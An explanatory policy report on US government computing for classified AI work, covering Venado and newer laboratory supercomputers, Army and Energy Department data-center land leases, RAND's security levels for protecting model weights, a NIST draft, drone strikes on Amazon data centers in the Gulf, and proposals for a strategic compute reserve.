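The Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories own supercomputers on classified networks. One of these supercomputers, Venado at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, has run OpenAI's reasoning models since August 2025. Federal land has not yet added any known computing power for secret work. The Energy Department and the military are offering land to companies that would build commercial data centers there for their own customers. The Army says it will receive some of the computing power at the first two sites, but it has not published a lease.

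### What is Venado?

Venado has 2,560 of NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with an accelerator, and 920 more chips without accelerators. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025) ranked it the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world. Los Alamos moved it to a classified network in 2025 and shares it with the two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Their scientists use it to study how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats, among other national security work.

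Venado, at Los Alamos, has about 90 times as many accelerators as the 28 that Central Command received in 2025. At 96 gigabytes each, Venado's accelerators have about 246,000 gigabytes of memory in total, about as much as 18 Grace Blackwell racks. At 16 chips per copy, Venado could run 160 copies of the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example at once.

The models share the machine with scientific simulations. The Decoder reported that about 15,000 scientists at the three laboratories planned to use OpenAI's models, or about six per chip. The announcements do not mention users from the CIA, the NSA or the military commands.

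### Why could Los Alamos take a frontier model when other agencies could not?

Los Alamos opened its Venado supercomputer in April 2024, nine months before it announced its partnership with OpenAI, so it had already paid for the expensive parts: the chips, liquid cooling and power supply. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) explains that the laboratory had always planned to move the machine to the secure network. A weapons laboratory also has secure buildings and many cleared staff. By contrast, the intelligence agencies had to find new money in 2026 and then wait for Amazon to prepare a data hall.

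The model also suited the hardware, since o3 could run on Grace Hopper chips. OpenAI was willing to supply it, and the two organizations had worked together before on AI safety and on testing how well models reason.

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer told congressional leaders that Venado "remains the exception" (Lehane, 2026). That may not hold for the newest models, because officials said in May 2026 that the latest ChatGPT versions require Grace Blackwell. If they do, Venado cannot run them either. It is unclear which OpenAI model Venado runs now.

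### Which newer machines are coming?

Los Alamos's main replacement is Mission, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Grace Blackwell. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026) describes three parts of the system. Ranger is for the most complex weapons simulations. Sandstone is for smaller simulations and for training AI models, including ones with more than 500 billion parameters. Starlight is for inference with frontier models.

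| Machine | Laboratory | Main use | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venado | Los Alamos | Classified science and OpenAI models | Running |
| Mission: Starlight | Los Alamos | Frontier-model inference | Delivery planned for November 2026, not publicly confirmed |
| Mission: Ranger and Sandstone | Los Alamos | Weapons simulation and AI training | Delivery planned for September 2027 |
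| Vision | Los Alamos | Fundamental science | Planned for 2027 or 2028 |
| Spectra | Sandia | Testing a new kind of chip on weapons simulations | Under evaluation |

Starlight is small but fast. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) describes it as a two-rack system in which each accelerator has more than 12 times the AI performance of one of Venado's. If each rack holds 72 accelerators, Starlight's 144 would match about 1,700 of Venado's, or two-thirds of Venado as a whole. The 12-fold figure is a design figure, and real models may gain less. Starlight would also have about 40,000 gigabytes of memory, enough for many copies of a very large model.

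Classified work begins some time after a supercomputer is delivered. Los Alamos National Laboratory plans to move Mission into classified production in March 2028 and has not given a separate date for classified work on Starlight. In October 2025, the laboratory expected Mission to be operational in 2027. The 2027 and 2028 dates may refer to different milestones, or the project may have slipped by a few months. Either way, more than two years will pass between the announcement and routine classified use, even at a laboratory with long experience of installing such machines.

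Sandia's Spectra is unlikely to help with frontier models. According to Converge Digest, it has 128 NextSilicon accelerators, which Sandia is testing on problems such as the fluid dynamics used to check that old warheads still work. To use Spectra, a developer would have to adapt its model to an unfamiliar chip.

The Energy Department's biggest AI machines are planned for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, which is not a weapons laboratory. Argonne is due to get Solstice, with 100,000 Blackwell accelerators, and Equinox, with 10,000, according to FedScoop. The laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* says researchers will use them to train models for open science. Solstice would have almost 40 times as many accelerators as Venado, but the department would have to isolate and accredit part of it before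 anyone could put secret data there.

### What is the national security part of the Genesis Mission?

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, to speed up science with AI. The Energy Department runs it and is combining its laboratories' computers, data and models into a shared platform. The program's reported size has grown quickly. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) describes it as a $320 million initiative, while Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) put it at $5 billion by July 2026. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of its projects, in areas including fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, so even at these two laboratories, much of the program's work is civilian research.

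The weapons agency has a separate classified effort. In the effort's first weeks, the agency asked companies how they could help develop and deploy AI on classified systems, with replies due by January 23, 2026. That month it also began a $10 million pilot with Amazon in a classified cloud, part of a $30 million contract that runs to 2027, according to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*. At the rental price assumed earlier, $10 million would rent one Grace Blackwell rack for about 19 months, which is enough to test ideas but too little to serve three laboratories.

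On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a larger cloud environment with Amazon for "Secret/Restricted Data". Restricted Data is a legal category that covers the design and production of nuclear weapons. The cloud was the first approved to process this data across the agency's sites. It connects laboratories and factories that previously had more trouble sharing tools, and it will host the agency's first Genesis Mission work. The agency did not say how many accelerators the cloud has or which models it offers.

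The agency therefore rents computing power from Amazon as well as owning supercomputers. Renting suits work that many sites share, because an engineer at a weapons factory may need a design tool every day but a supercomputer only rarely. It also makes part of the Genesis Mission dependent on the same supplier as the intelligence agencies.

One early physical result is Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle that NNSA (2026) presented a week before the cloud announcement. Engineers developed it with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing, and the agency says they went from design to flight testing faster and more cheaply than usual. It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from AI, since 3D printing alone can shorten such a project considerably.

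### Do the laboratories' partnerships with AI companies create security risks?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies supports the national laboratories' partnerships with AI companies, but in its paper *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, research intern Jacob Wentz argues that they give hackers more ways in. The weapons systems are on isolated networks, but much of the surrounding research is not. Scientists often prepare data, train models and work with outside partners on less restricted systems.

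As the laboratories strengthen their own defenses, hackers have more reason to attack a partner with weaker ones. Wentz cites Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that has used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to take data from valuable targets. The administration's proposed American Science Cloud would share laboratory data with universities and companies, and each new member would be another possible target.

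Wentz's most unusual concern is that American officials might mistake the theft of an AI model for spying on nuclear weapons. If Chinese hackers broke into a shared research system to steal a company's unreleased model, officials might respond much more harshly than they would to commercial theft. That prospect could deter some hackers, but it could also turn an ordinary theft into an international crisis.

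The essay does not give an example of this happening, and the risk seems lowest for the partnership that has received the most attention. OpenAI's model runs on Venado inside a classified network, so scientists do not send questions about plutonium to the company's servers. The argument applies better to unclassified projects with many partners. Wentz recommends requiring strict identity checks for the Science Cloud and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. He also wants Congress to renew the law that protects companies that share information about cyber threats, and he wants the government to treat frontier AI developers as critical infrastructure.

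### Why is the government offering land for data centers?

In January 2025, a few days before leaving office, President Biden ordered the Pentagon and the Energy Department to each find at least three federal sites for private AI data centers. President Trump revoked that order in July and issued his own, which told the military to "identify suitable sites on military installations" and lease them to developers, according to In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*.

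The Energy Department chose four sites that July: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All four have a long nuclear history and large areas of government land. None is among the three laboratories that share Venado.

The main aim was to help the American AI industry build faster. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), a Washington think tank's advice to the department, called energy a critical bottleneck, blamed it partly on slow permits, and warned that companies might otherwise build abroad. CNAS also saw a chance to protect data centers better than commercial standards require. Neither goal depends on the government using the computers, and a company that rents land at Paducah could serve only commercial customers.

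Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth blurred this distinction in his January 2026 speech when he said that Trump's order "directed us to build data centers on military land", as quoted by Air University. The order was about leasing land to companies that build data centers for themselves. The AI Arsenal, which the Pentagon would own, is a separate plan.

### How does an Army lease work?

The Army offered land at four bases in January 2026, and on March 26 it conditionally picked companies for two of them. U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) names Carlyle, an investment firm, for 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas. The Army chose CyrusOne, a data-center company owned by KKR and BlackRock funds, for 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. It expected the first part of the Fort Bliss center to open by the end of September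 2027 and the first part of the Dugway center two years later.

The selections only began exclusive negotiations. An Army spokesperson said in Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* that a detailed environmental review must come before any final lease. Citing another reporter, In These Times wrote in December that Carlyle had leased the Fort Bliss land, but the Army does not appear to have confirmed this.

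The basic terms are in U.S. Army's *Enhanced Use Lease for Commercial Data Centers* (2026), the January request for proposals:

- The Army keeps the land and leases it for 50 years.
- The company pays for the data center, builds it, owns it and runs it.
- The company pays rent worth at least the lease's fair market value, which the Army determines through an appraisal. It can pay in cash, in services or in both.
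- The project must be viable without any money or commitment from the Army.
- The company must restore the land before the lease ends.

The Army's stated objective was to "maximize the financial return" from the land, and the published description did not require computing power. By spring, the Army was presenting the projects as a source of computing power. The spokesperson told Truthout that the companies would provide "a key portion of the dedicated data computation capabilities" instead of paying cash rent, and could sell the rest commercially.

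The developers must also supply their own power and water, according to DefenseScoop's *Army picks companies to build commercial data centers*. Truthout, citing the local news site El Paso Matters, gives the planned size at Fort Bliss as three gigawatts, more electricity than all 460,000 of the local utility's customers use.

The three-gigawatt figure is hard to reconcile with the reported budget. 李's *以土地换算力* ("Trading Land for Computing Power") cites the Financial Times for an investment of about $2 billion in each project. At the earlier estimate of $8 million per rack, including its share of the building, $2 billion would pay for 250 racks. Together they would draw 30 megawatts, or 1 percent of three gigawatts. The $2 billion may cover only a first phase, or only buildings that tenants would fill with their own chips.

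### Does a commercial data center on a base give the military any computing power?

A data center on federal land gives the government computing power only if the lease provides it. The Army says its leases at Fort Bliss and Dugway will, but it has not published the number of chips, their type or the share of each data center that it would control.

The rent rule guarantees very little computing power. If the appraiser values the Fort Bliss land at $1,000 an acre per year, the rent would be about $1.4 million, enough to pay for 16 accelerators for a year at the earlier price of $10 per chip per hour. At $10,000 an acre, it would pay for 158, or about two Grace Blackwell racks. Both land values are assumptions. The Army can negotiate for more than the minimum, and the phrase "a key portion" of a huge data center suggests that it expects to. But desert land is usually cheap and AI chips are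 expensive, so a fair exchange may leave the Army with a small share.

Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen fears a "sweetheart deal" that gives developers a large subsidy. The Army replies that it gets essential computing without paying for construction, and that the companies take all the financial risk. Outsiders can't judge who is right without the appraisal and the final terms. The value of the land should include the benefit of building on a base, which may be worth far more to a developer than the desert itself.

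Even a generous share might not help with classified work, because a commercial hall on a base would need the same conversion and accreditation as one anywhere else. 李 reports that the Army eventually wants campuses that combine commercial computing with sensitive military data, but the Army has not announced an accredited hall at either site. Without one, the Army could still use its share for unclassified work such as logistics planning, which could free some money for classified systems.

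| Offer | Length of lease | What the military would receive | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Bliss and Dugway | 50 years | A share of the computing power, size unpublished | Companies picked; no lease published |
| Army's November offer at nine bases | 25 years, possibly longer | Backup power for the base | Proposals due January 18, 2027 |
| Air Force bases | Unclear | Unclear | Mostly at the bidding stage |

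In 2025, the Air Force began seeking developers for land at five bases, in Tennessee, California, New Jersey, Arizona and Georgia, and it later added three sites in Alaska. 李 reports that most of the newer military projects had not reached a formal contract.

The Army's November offer differs from its March deals. It covers nine bases, including Fort Hood and Fort Bragg, which the Army had already offered in January. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, reports that the Army would prefer a power plant with a data center, would consider a power plant alone, and will reject a data center alone. Developers must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*. The Army could therefore lease out land at all nine bases and gain a more reliable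 electricity supply without getting any chips.

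## How are these data centers protected against theft and attack?

The US government protects classified AI data centers mainly with its ordinary rules for secret information, which require isolated networks, accredited buildings and staff with security clearances. In 2025 the Trump administration called for a tougher technical standard for AI facilities, but as of early December 2026 the public part of that work was still an incomplete draft. No operator appears to have publicly shown that its data center meets the highest security level researchers have proposed. Physical attack is also a danger. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East, and Amazon expected some repairs to take months.

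### What does "high-security" mean for AI?

The ordinary rules are mostly meant to keep secret documents from people not cleared to read them. An AI data center also holds a model's weights, which are valuable in themselves. The research organization RAND explains why in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Training Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million, but a thief who copied the weights would need only the model's design and enough chips to run it. The thief could also remove the developer's safety training.

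Classified data centers often run models whose weights are also stored in commercial data centers, and a spy would probably target the less protected copy. Extra security at the classified site therefore does little to protect the weights of a widely sold model. It does much more to protect unreleased models, models that an agency has adapted using secret data, and the questions analysts ask.

A model's large file size helps defenders because it makes the model slower to copy. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which a thief could copy in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If the hardware let only one megabit per second leave the room, the same theft would take three months. That rate could still carry written answers to about 600 analysts at once, but it would be far too slow for training one model across several sites. Some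 of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels based on the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added protection |
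|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output; four independent layers |
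| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

RAND's security levels are separate from the Pentagon's impact levels, so a system approved for Impact Level 6 does not automatically meet SL5, or even SL4. SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for top-secret compartmented intelligence and adds much more, such as mathematical checks of key hardware and strict limits on suppliers.

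Isolation alone is not enough, because attackers can reach an isolated network through an insider, an infected device or a tampered component. RAND points out that even US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear program have suffered severe breaches.

The experts largely agreed on the lower levels but not on the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL5 is therefore best understood as a demanding target, but meeting it would not guarantee safety.

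### How close does any facility come to SL5?

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security agencies. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most leading AI developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. This was a personal estimate, but an informed one, because Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with the developers' security staff.

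The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In March 2026 it published a first draft of a standard covering the measures that take longest to prepare. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The design puts the model weights in enclaves within an isolated network. Each enclave sits in a single building, runs only approved software and has a physical limit on how much data can leave. Where the wider network connects two sites, the data passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one device does not expose the data.

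Current chips do not fully support this design. Thiergart and colleagues want an accelerator to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of that protection, and chipmakers do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so an agency that gets Grace Blackwell racks will still have some of these gaps.

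Classified data centers probably come closer to SL5 than commercial ones because they already have isolated networks, secure buildings and cleared staff. The task force can only approximate government clearances with private vetting, and is unsure whether that would be enough. *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 research agenda, argues that only the government has the powers needed for SL5, including counterintelligence support against foreign infiltrators. But operators of classified sites do not publish their security ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how close any of them comes to SL5.

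### What has the government asked for?

The administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* says that data centers running AI on the most sensitive government data must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". That is close to RAND's definition of SL5, although the plan does not use the term. The plan recommends that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead the development of new technical standards. It also calls for agencies to use classified computing more.

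In NSPM-11, a national security memorandum, Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA until October 3, 2026 to form security partnerships with "willing" companies. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, run practice attacks and help protect data centers. Companies can decline, so the partnerships may leave out the developers with the weakest security.

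Officials had the same deadline to write baseline security practices for AI in the national security agencies, and methods for testing high-security systems. It is unclear whether they finished either. Trump asked only for "appropriate high security requirements" at the new computing facilities, which leaves the agencies to decide which attackers to plan for.

### Is there a technical standard yet?

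*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, covers the computing environment of AI data centers: the chips, storage, management systems and the points where users connect. It leaves the building, power and cooling controls, staff and supply chain to a related project. NIST published the draft on July 27, 2026 and took comments until September 25.

Some warnings about data center security apply directly to classified clouds. If an operator does not properly clear an accelerator's memory between jobs, the next user may be able to read the previous user's data. That would matter if two agencies with different secrets shared a rack. Each server also has a small management processor that runs independently of the main operating system, and an attacker who controls it may keep access even after a complete reinstallation of the software.

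The draft analyzes threats and makes basic recommendations, and Guo and Tomlinson themselves write that AI data centers lack established security standards. NIST guidelines also do not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems approve. The draft is therefore a foundation for the standard the administration wanted, but a military builder could not use it as a specification. It may still influence contracts. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that earlier voluntary NIST guidance became part of federal purchasing rules.

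### What happened to Amazon's data centers in March 2026?

On March 1, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones "directly struck" two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain, damaging it, Amazon said, according to Fortune (2026). The attacks damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply.

At first, about 60 Amazon services were down in the region, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Customers lost access to banking, payment, ride-hailing and food delivery services. Two months later, Amazon still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and expected recovery to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

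It is unclear whether the strikes affected military users. The US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud but has not disclosed whether it lost any service. All three data centers belonged to Amazon's ordinary commercial regions, and there is no public evidence that a secret network failed. Iranian state media said Iran attacked the sites to find out whether they supported US military and intelligence work. If that is true, Iran acted on suspicion alone, and a cloud company's civilian customers may be at risk even if the company has no military customers nearby.

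### Why did the backups fail?

Amazon divides each region into "availability zones", separate data centers that back each other up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, so the standard recovery plans failed.

Those plans work well against accidents. If two data centers each have a 1 percent chance of a serious fire in a given year, and the fires are unrelated, the chance of both burning that year is 1 in 10,000. But an attacker can hit both on the same night. Customers needed a working copy of their systems in a different region, preferably in another country.

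For classified work, an agency could keep a copy in each of Amazon's two regions at its classification level, but it would also need spare chips. If two equal sites each run at 80 percent of capacity and one is destroyed, the other can take on only a quarter of the lost work. To take on all of it, each site would have to run at no more than 50 percent. With five equal sites, each could run at 80 percent, and if one were lost, the other four could take on all its work. Several medium-sized sites therefore need less idle equipment than two large ones, as long as they are far enough apart.

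But dispersal makes theft easier. Every extra site holds another copy of the weights and needs its own guards, administrators and inspections. RAND recommends keeping copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. An agency would choose fewer sites if it worried mainly about spies, and more if it worried mainly about missiles or power failures. For ordinary inference with a commercially available model, I think agencies should usually choose more sites, because a spy could look for the same weights elsewhere.

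### The American Security Project on continuity of compute

The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, uses "continuity of compute" to mean keeping AI data centers running through attacks and accidents. Its report *Securing the Stack* (June 2026) finds that the United States lacks the spare computing power to do this reliably. Full protection against equipment failure requires a duplicate of the whole system, including power, cooling and chips. Protection against a regional disaster also requires sites hundreds of miles apart. But about 60 percent of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026.

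An attacker may be able to disable a data center through the utilities that supply its power and water. Even a hardened, accredited building would lose electricity if public power failed and its generators ran out of fuel. Large cooling systems can use millions of gallons of water a day, often from small utilities with few IT staff. Hackers linked to China spent ten months inside the computer network of one Massachusetts town's electricity and water utility.

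The think tank wants the government to name AI data centers as the country's 17th "critical infrastructure" sector, which would give one federal agency the lead in protecting them. This would most help commercial sites and the utilities that serve both commercial and classified sites, since the Pentagon and the NSA already oversee security on classified networks. The think tank also calls for at least $500 billion more for AI computing and $2 billion for defenses by 2030. These totals are rough. For the $2 billion, for example, it cites a property adviser's guide to data center costs.

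### Should security come before speed?

Stricter security leaves fewer agencies with computing power in the near term. By the earlier estimate, hardening the buildings could cut the AI Arsenal from 3,700 racks to 2,500. If the Pentagon kept half of that capacity free as backup, 1,250 racks' worth would be left for daily work.

Security rules also narrow the choice of suppliers. For SL5, RAND would accept hardware only from the organization itself or an extremely reliable source. The American Security Project reports that US companies buy circuit boards, optical parts and, more recently, liquid-cooling equipment from China. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends moving such supply chains to more trusted countries. That would remove a way for China to plant faulty parts or cut off supplies, but an immediate ban could delay the liquid-cooled racks that agencies are waiting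 for. In a separate study, RAND warns that overly strict security requirements could shut out small companies.

#### The case for security first

People who put security first argue that stolen weights cannot be recovered and that many protections are hard to add later. Thiergart and colleagues say builders must plan secure construction and hardware years ahead. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argues that competition discourages companies from acting alone, because a developer that spends heavily on security may fall behind its rivals. It proposes offering companies faster permits and easier access to power in return for stronger security. In another essay for IFP, members of the RAND team propose a national "sprint" to SL5.

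#### The case against delay

The opposing view is that an agency without modern AI is also at risk, because it may miss a warning in its own intercepts while a rival moves ahead. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from prioritizing caution to prioritizing speed, though Trump also ordered the security work described above.

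Delays in opening classified data halls can also weaken security, because analysts may use unclassified networks instead. A classified hall that meets today's rules but falls short of SL5 would be safer than those networks.

Thiergart, who wants SL5 soon, accepts part of this argument. Thiergart warned in a 2025 talk that US clearances are too slow for the AI industry, that many of the industry's engineers are not citizens, and that tightly compartmentalizing information would make research much less productive. These problems mainly affect developers, whose engineers need to change and retrain models. An agency that only runs a finished model can accept tighter limits on access and outgoing data.

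The government could keep opening halls under the existing classified rules and save the full SL5 measures for models that are unreleased or contain secrets, since not every hall needs the same level of protection. New buildings should still have the shielding, isolated wiring and backup power that SL5 would require, because adding them later could mean shutting down a hall that agencies already depend on.

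## Should the government own, rent or reserve its compute?

Owning is usually cheapest for AI racks that an agency keeps busy most of the day, and renting is usually cheapest for occasional work. At late-2026 prices, the break-even point at which owning a Grace Blackwell rack for four years costs the same as renting by the hour is between 24 and 50 percent use, not counting the cost of a new building. An emergency right to use commercial machines costs little in ordinary times, but it is of little use for secret work unless officials have accredited the data halls beforehand.

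| | Own | Rent in a classified cloud | Emergency right to commercial machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Chips, hall, power and staff | Hours or tokens used, or a reservation | Perhaps a standby fee, then the use itself |
| Who bears the cost of idle chips | The government | The provider, unless the agency reserves them | Nobody, as other customers use them |
| Who decides when to replace chips | The government, if Congress pays | The provider | The provider |
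| Ready for secret data | After accreditation | Yes | Usually not |

The government already owns machines such as Venado and rents from Amazon and others. The AI Arsenal would shift the balance toward owning. The America First Policy Institute suggests a mixed arrangement, in which big cloud companies could help build secure data centers in return for part of the ownership or revenue. That would lower the initial cost to taxpayers, but a company with a share would expect a say in how the agencies used the site.

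A government that owns its compute can decide whose work comes first and when to shut a machine down. If it rents, it can get some of that control by contract. As Nguyen and Horowitz explain, NSPM-11 calls for terms that require a company to get the government's approval before disabling or degrading a system in use.

### OpenAI's case for "strategic compute"

On May 26, 2026, four days after the New York Times report on the chip shortage, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote to both parties' leaders in the House and Senate. He asked them to work with the administration on a supply of "strategic compute", OpenAI's term for chips, data centers, energy and technical operators that the government keeps ready to run the most advanced models.

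Lehane's argument is mainly about timing. Frontier models improve within months, but bringing new compute into service takes much longer. If an agency orders chips only when it sees a model it wants, developers will have newer models before the chips are running, so the compute has to be in place before the agency chooses a model.

Lehane's main example is cyber defense. OpenAI saw a sharp jump between one generation of models and the next in their ability to threaten critical infrastructure and to help defend it. An agency without suitable machines could be "still preparing for the last capability jump when the next one arrives". He concludes that the government needs compute that is dedicated, secure, "refreshable" and under its control.

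The government can get a new model sooner by using existing secure servers than by building a data center. Microsoft put GPT-5.2 on its top-secret cloud about five weeks after the public release because it already had servers there. A new secure data center would take 18 months even on an ambitious schedule. A developer that released a major model every four months would release four more in that time.

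His argument is weaker where it assumes that new models need new chips, because Anthropic's Mythos could reportedly run on older ones. OpenAI might be able to shorten the delay itself by supporting older machines for longer, though that would take engineering work.

Lehane also leaves the hardest choices to Congress and the administration. He doesn't propose an amount of compute, a budget or an owner. "Under government control" could mean a data center the Pentagon owns, or a long lease that gives it priority access to a cloud company's machines.

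OpenAI would gain from such a policy because each new Grace Blackwell rack on a classified network would give its newest models somewhere to run. It also has a large stake in data centers. In comments to the White House, OpenAI (2025) described plans for nearly seven gigawatts of capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years.

OpenAI had asked for federal help before. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that it told the White House that direct funding could speed up deliveries of transformers and other grid equipment. It also proposed a strategic reserve of the raw materials for AI systems. Soon afterwards its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop", or guarantee, the financing of data centers. She withdrew the remark, and White House officials indicated that they were not considering such guarantees.

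OpenAI's commercial interest is a good reason to check its argument, but others with no models to sell have described the same shortage. Lehane's letter is most useful as an argument for planning ahead, and is little help to Congress in deciding how much compute to buy.

### Is a compute reserve like an oil reserve?

Lehane compares strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, but acknowledges that they differ. Congress created that stockpile of crude oil in 1975, after an Arab oil embargo. The comparison works for supply disruptions. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there could cut off deliveries for years. Servers the government had already installed would keep working and become much more valuable.

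But oil keeps its value in storage far better than chips do. A barrel stored in a cavern for ten years still yields about the same amount of fuel. A $3.9 million rack with a useful life of four years loses about $2,700 in value a day, even if nobody turns it on. A reserve of 1,000 idle racks would lose almost $1 billion a year.

The government also cannot save up computing time. A rack that sits idle for 51 weeks can still do only one week's work in the 52nd. An old chip may not run the model an agency needs, whereas a refinery can usually process oil that is decades old.

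Unlike oil, compute is not depleted by use. An agency can run translations and research on its chips every day, then suspend that work in an emergency to free them for urgent tasks. Lehane asks for a "dedicated, ready" supply and does not say that the chips should sit idle. The aging of chips is therefore a strong objection to a stockpile of idle chips, but a weaker one to a fleet that agencies use constantly and replace regularly.

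### Could the government call up existing machines?

The White House National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) proposed a reserve that would keep very few machines idle. Government, university and commercial computer owners would form a coalition and make their machines available in a crisis. The paper compared this to the Merchant Marine and the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which let the military call on civilian ships and aircraft.

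The idea came from the pandemic, when government, industry and universities formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium in March 2020. The consortium had a system for allocating computing time within a week and grew to 43 members. It reviewed more than 180 research proposals and supported over 100 projects.

Its weaknesses are more relevant to national security. Members had to divert machines and staff from other research, which delayed it. They also had no formal agreements for handling private or sensitive information, so they supported only open, publishable research. The National Science and Technology Council wanted the reserve to cover defense and cybersecurity too, with agreements negotiated in advance, written rules for activating it, and at least one exercise a year.

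Under the plan, the government would pay for about 20 percent more computing than a participating agency normally needed. The agency would use the extra capacity for its own work in ordinary times but give up a much larger share of its system in an emergency. An agency with 100 Grace Blackwell racks would buy 20 more, for about $78 million. The program office and shared software would add only $4 million a year across the whole reserve.

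The government has tested parts of this on a small scale. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, lists a pilot office whose members include the Pentagon, the Army and the Energy Department. It also lists a March 2025 workshop and a December 2024 report on a tabletop exercise. These are signs of planning, but they do not show that an agency could call up any machines today.

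The comparison with aircraft is too optimistic for classified AI. An airliner can carry soldiers almost unmodified, but converting and accrediting a commercial data hall for classified work would probably take longer than many crises last. A reserve for classified work would therefore need halls that officials had inspected in advance and that already had isolated wiring.

An emergency could also damage the reserve itself. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which builds supercomputers, raised this problem when the White House asked for comments on the idea. Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers later showed how it could happen. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) reports that David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, called a wartime shortfall in computing potentially "catastrophic". His warning is a reason to have more capacity, but not to prefer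 commercial machines over government ones.

#### Priority agreements and compulsory orders

The *2025 AI Action Plan* proposes a more military version of the same idea, recommending that the Pentagon lead agreements with cloud companies and other operators for priority access to computing in a national emergency. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has signed any.

A useful agreement would have to settle details that the plan leaves open. Suppose the Pentagon needs 5,000 chips during a war. The contract should say which chips the company must provide, how many hours it has to clear them of other work, and what it may charge. It should also protect the company from lawsuits by the customers it displaces. Chips on an ordinary commercial network could run only unclassified jobs, so they would free up classified machines only if those machines had been running unclassified jobs.

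The government can also get priority access to compute without an agreement in place. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law whose powers Congress must periodically renew, lets the government put its national defense orders ahead of a supplier's other business. Suppliers generally have to accept these orders, and the government pays for what it receives.

If NVIDIA had promised its next 500 racks to commercial customers, a priority order could move 100 of them to an intelligence agency. This would help if the agency had an empty, accredited hall with liquid cooling. If the hall did not exist yet, priority orders for electrical transformers and cooling equipment might shorten construction, but the agency would still need a site, workers and money. Heavy use of priority orders would also take chips from the developers whose models the agencies want.

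These emergency powers are therefore better at getting chips for a finished building, or extra capacity for unclassified work, than at creating classified compute.

### When does owning a rack pay?

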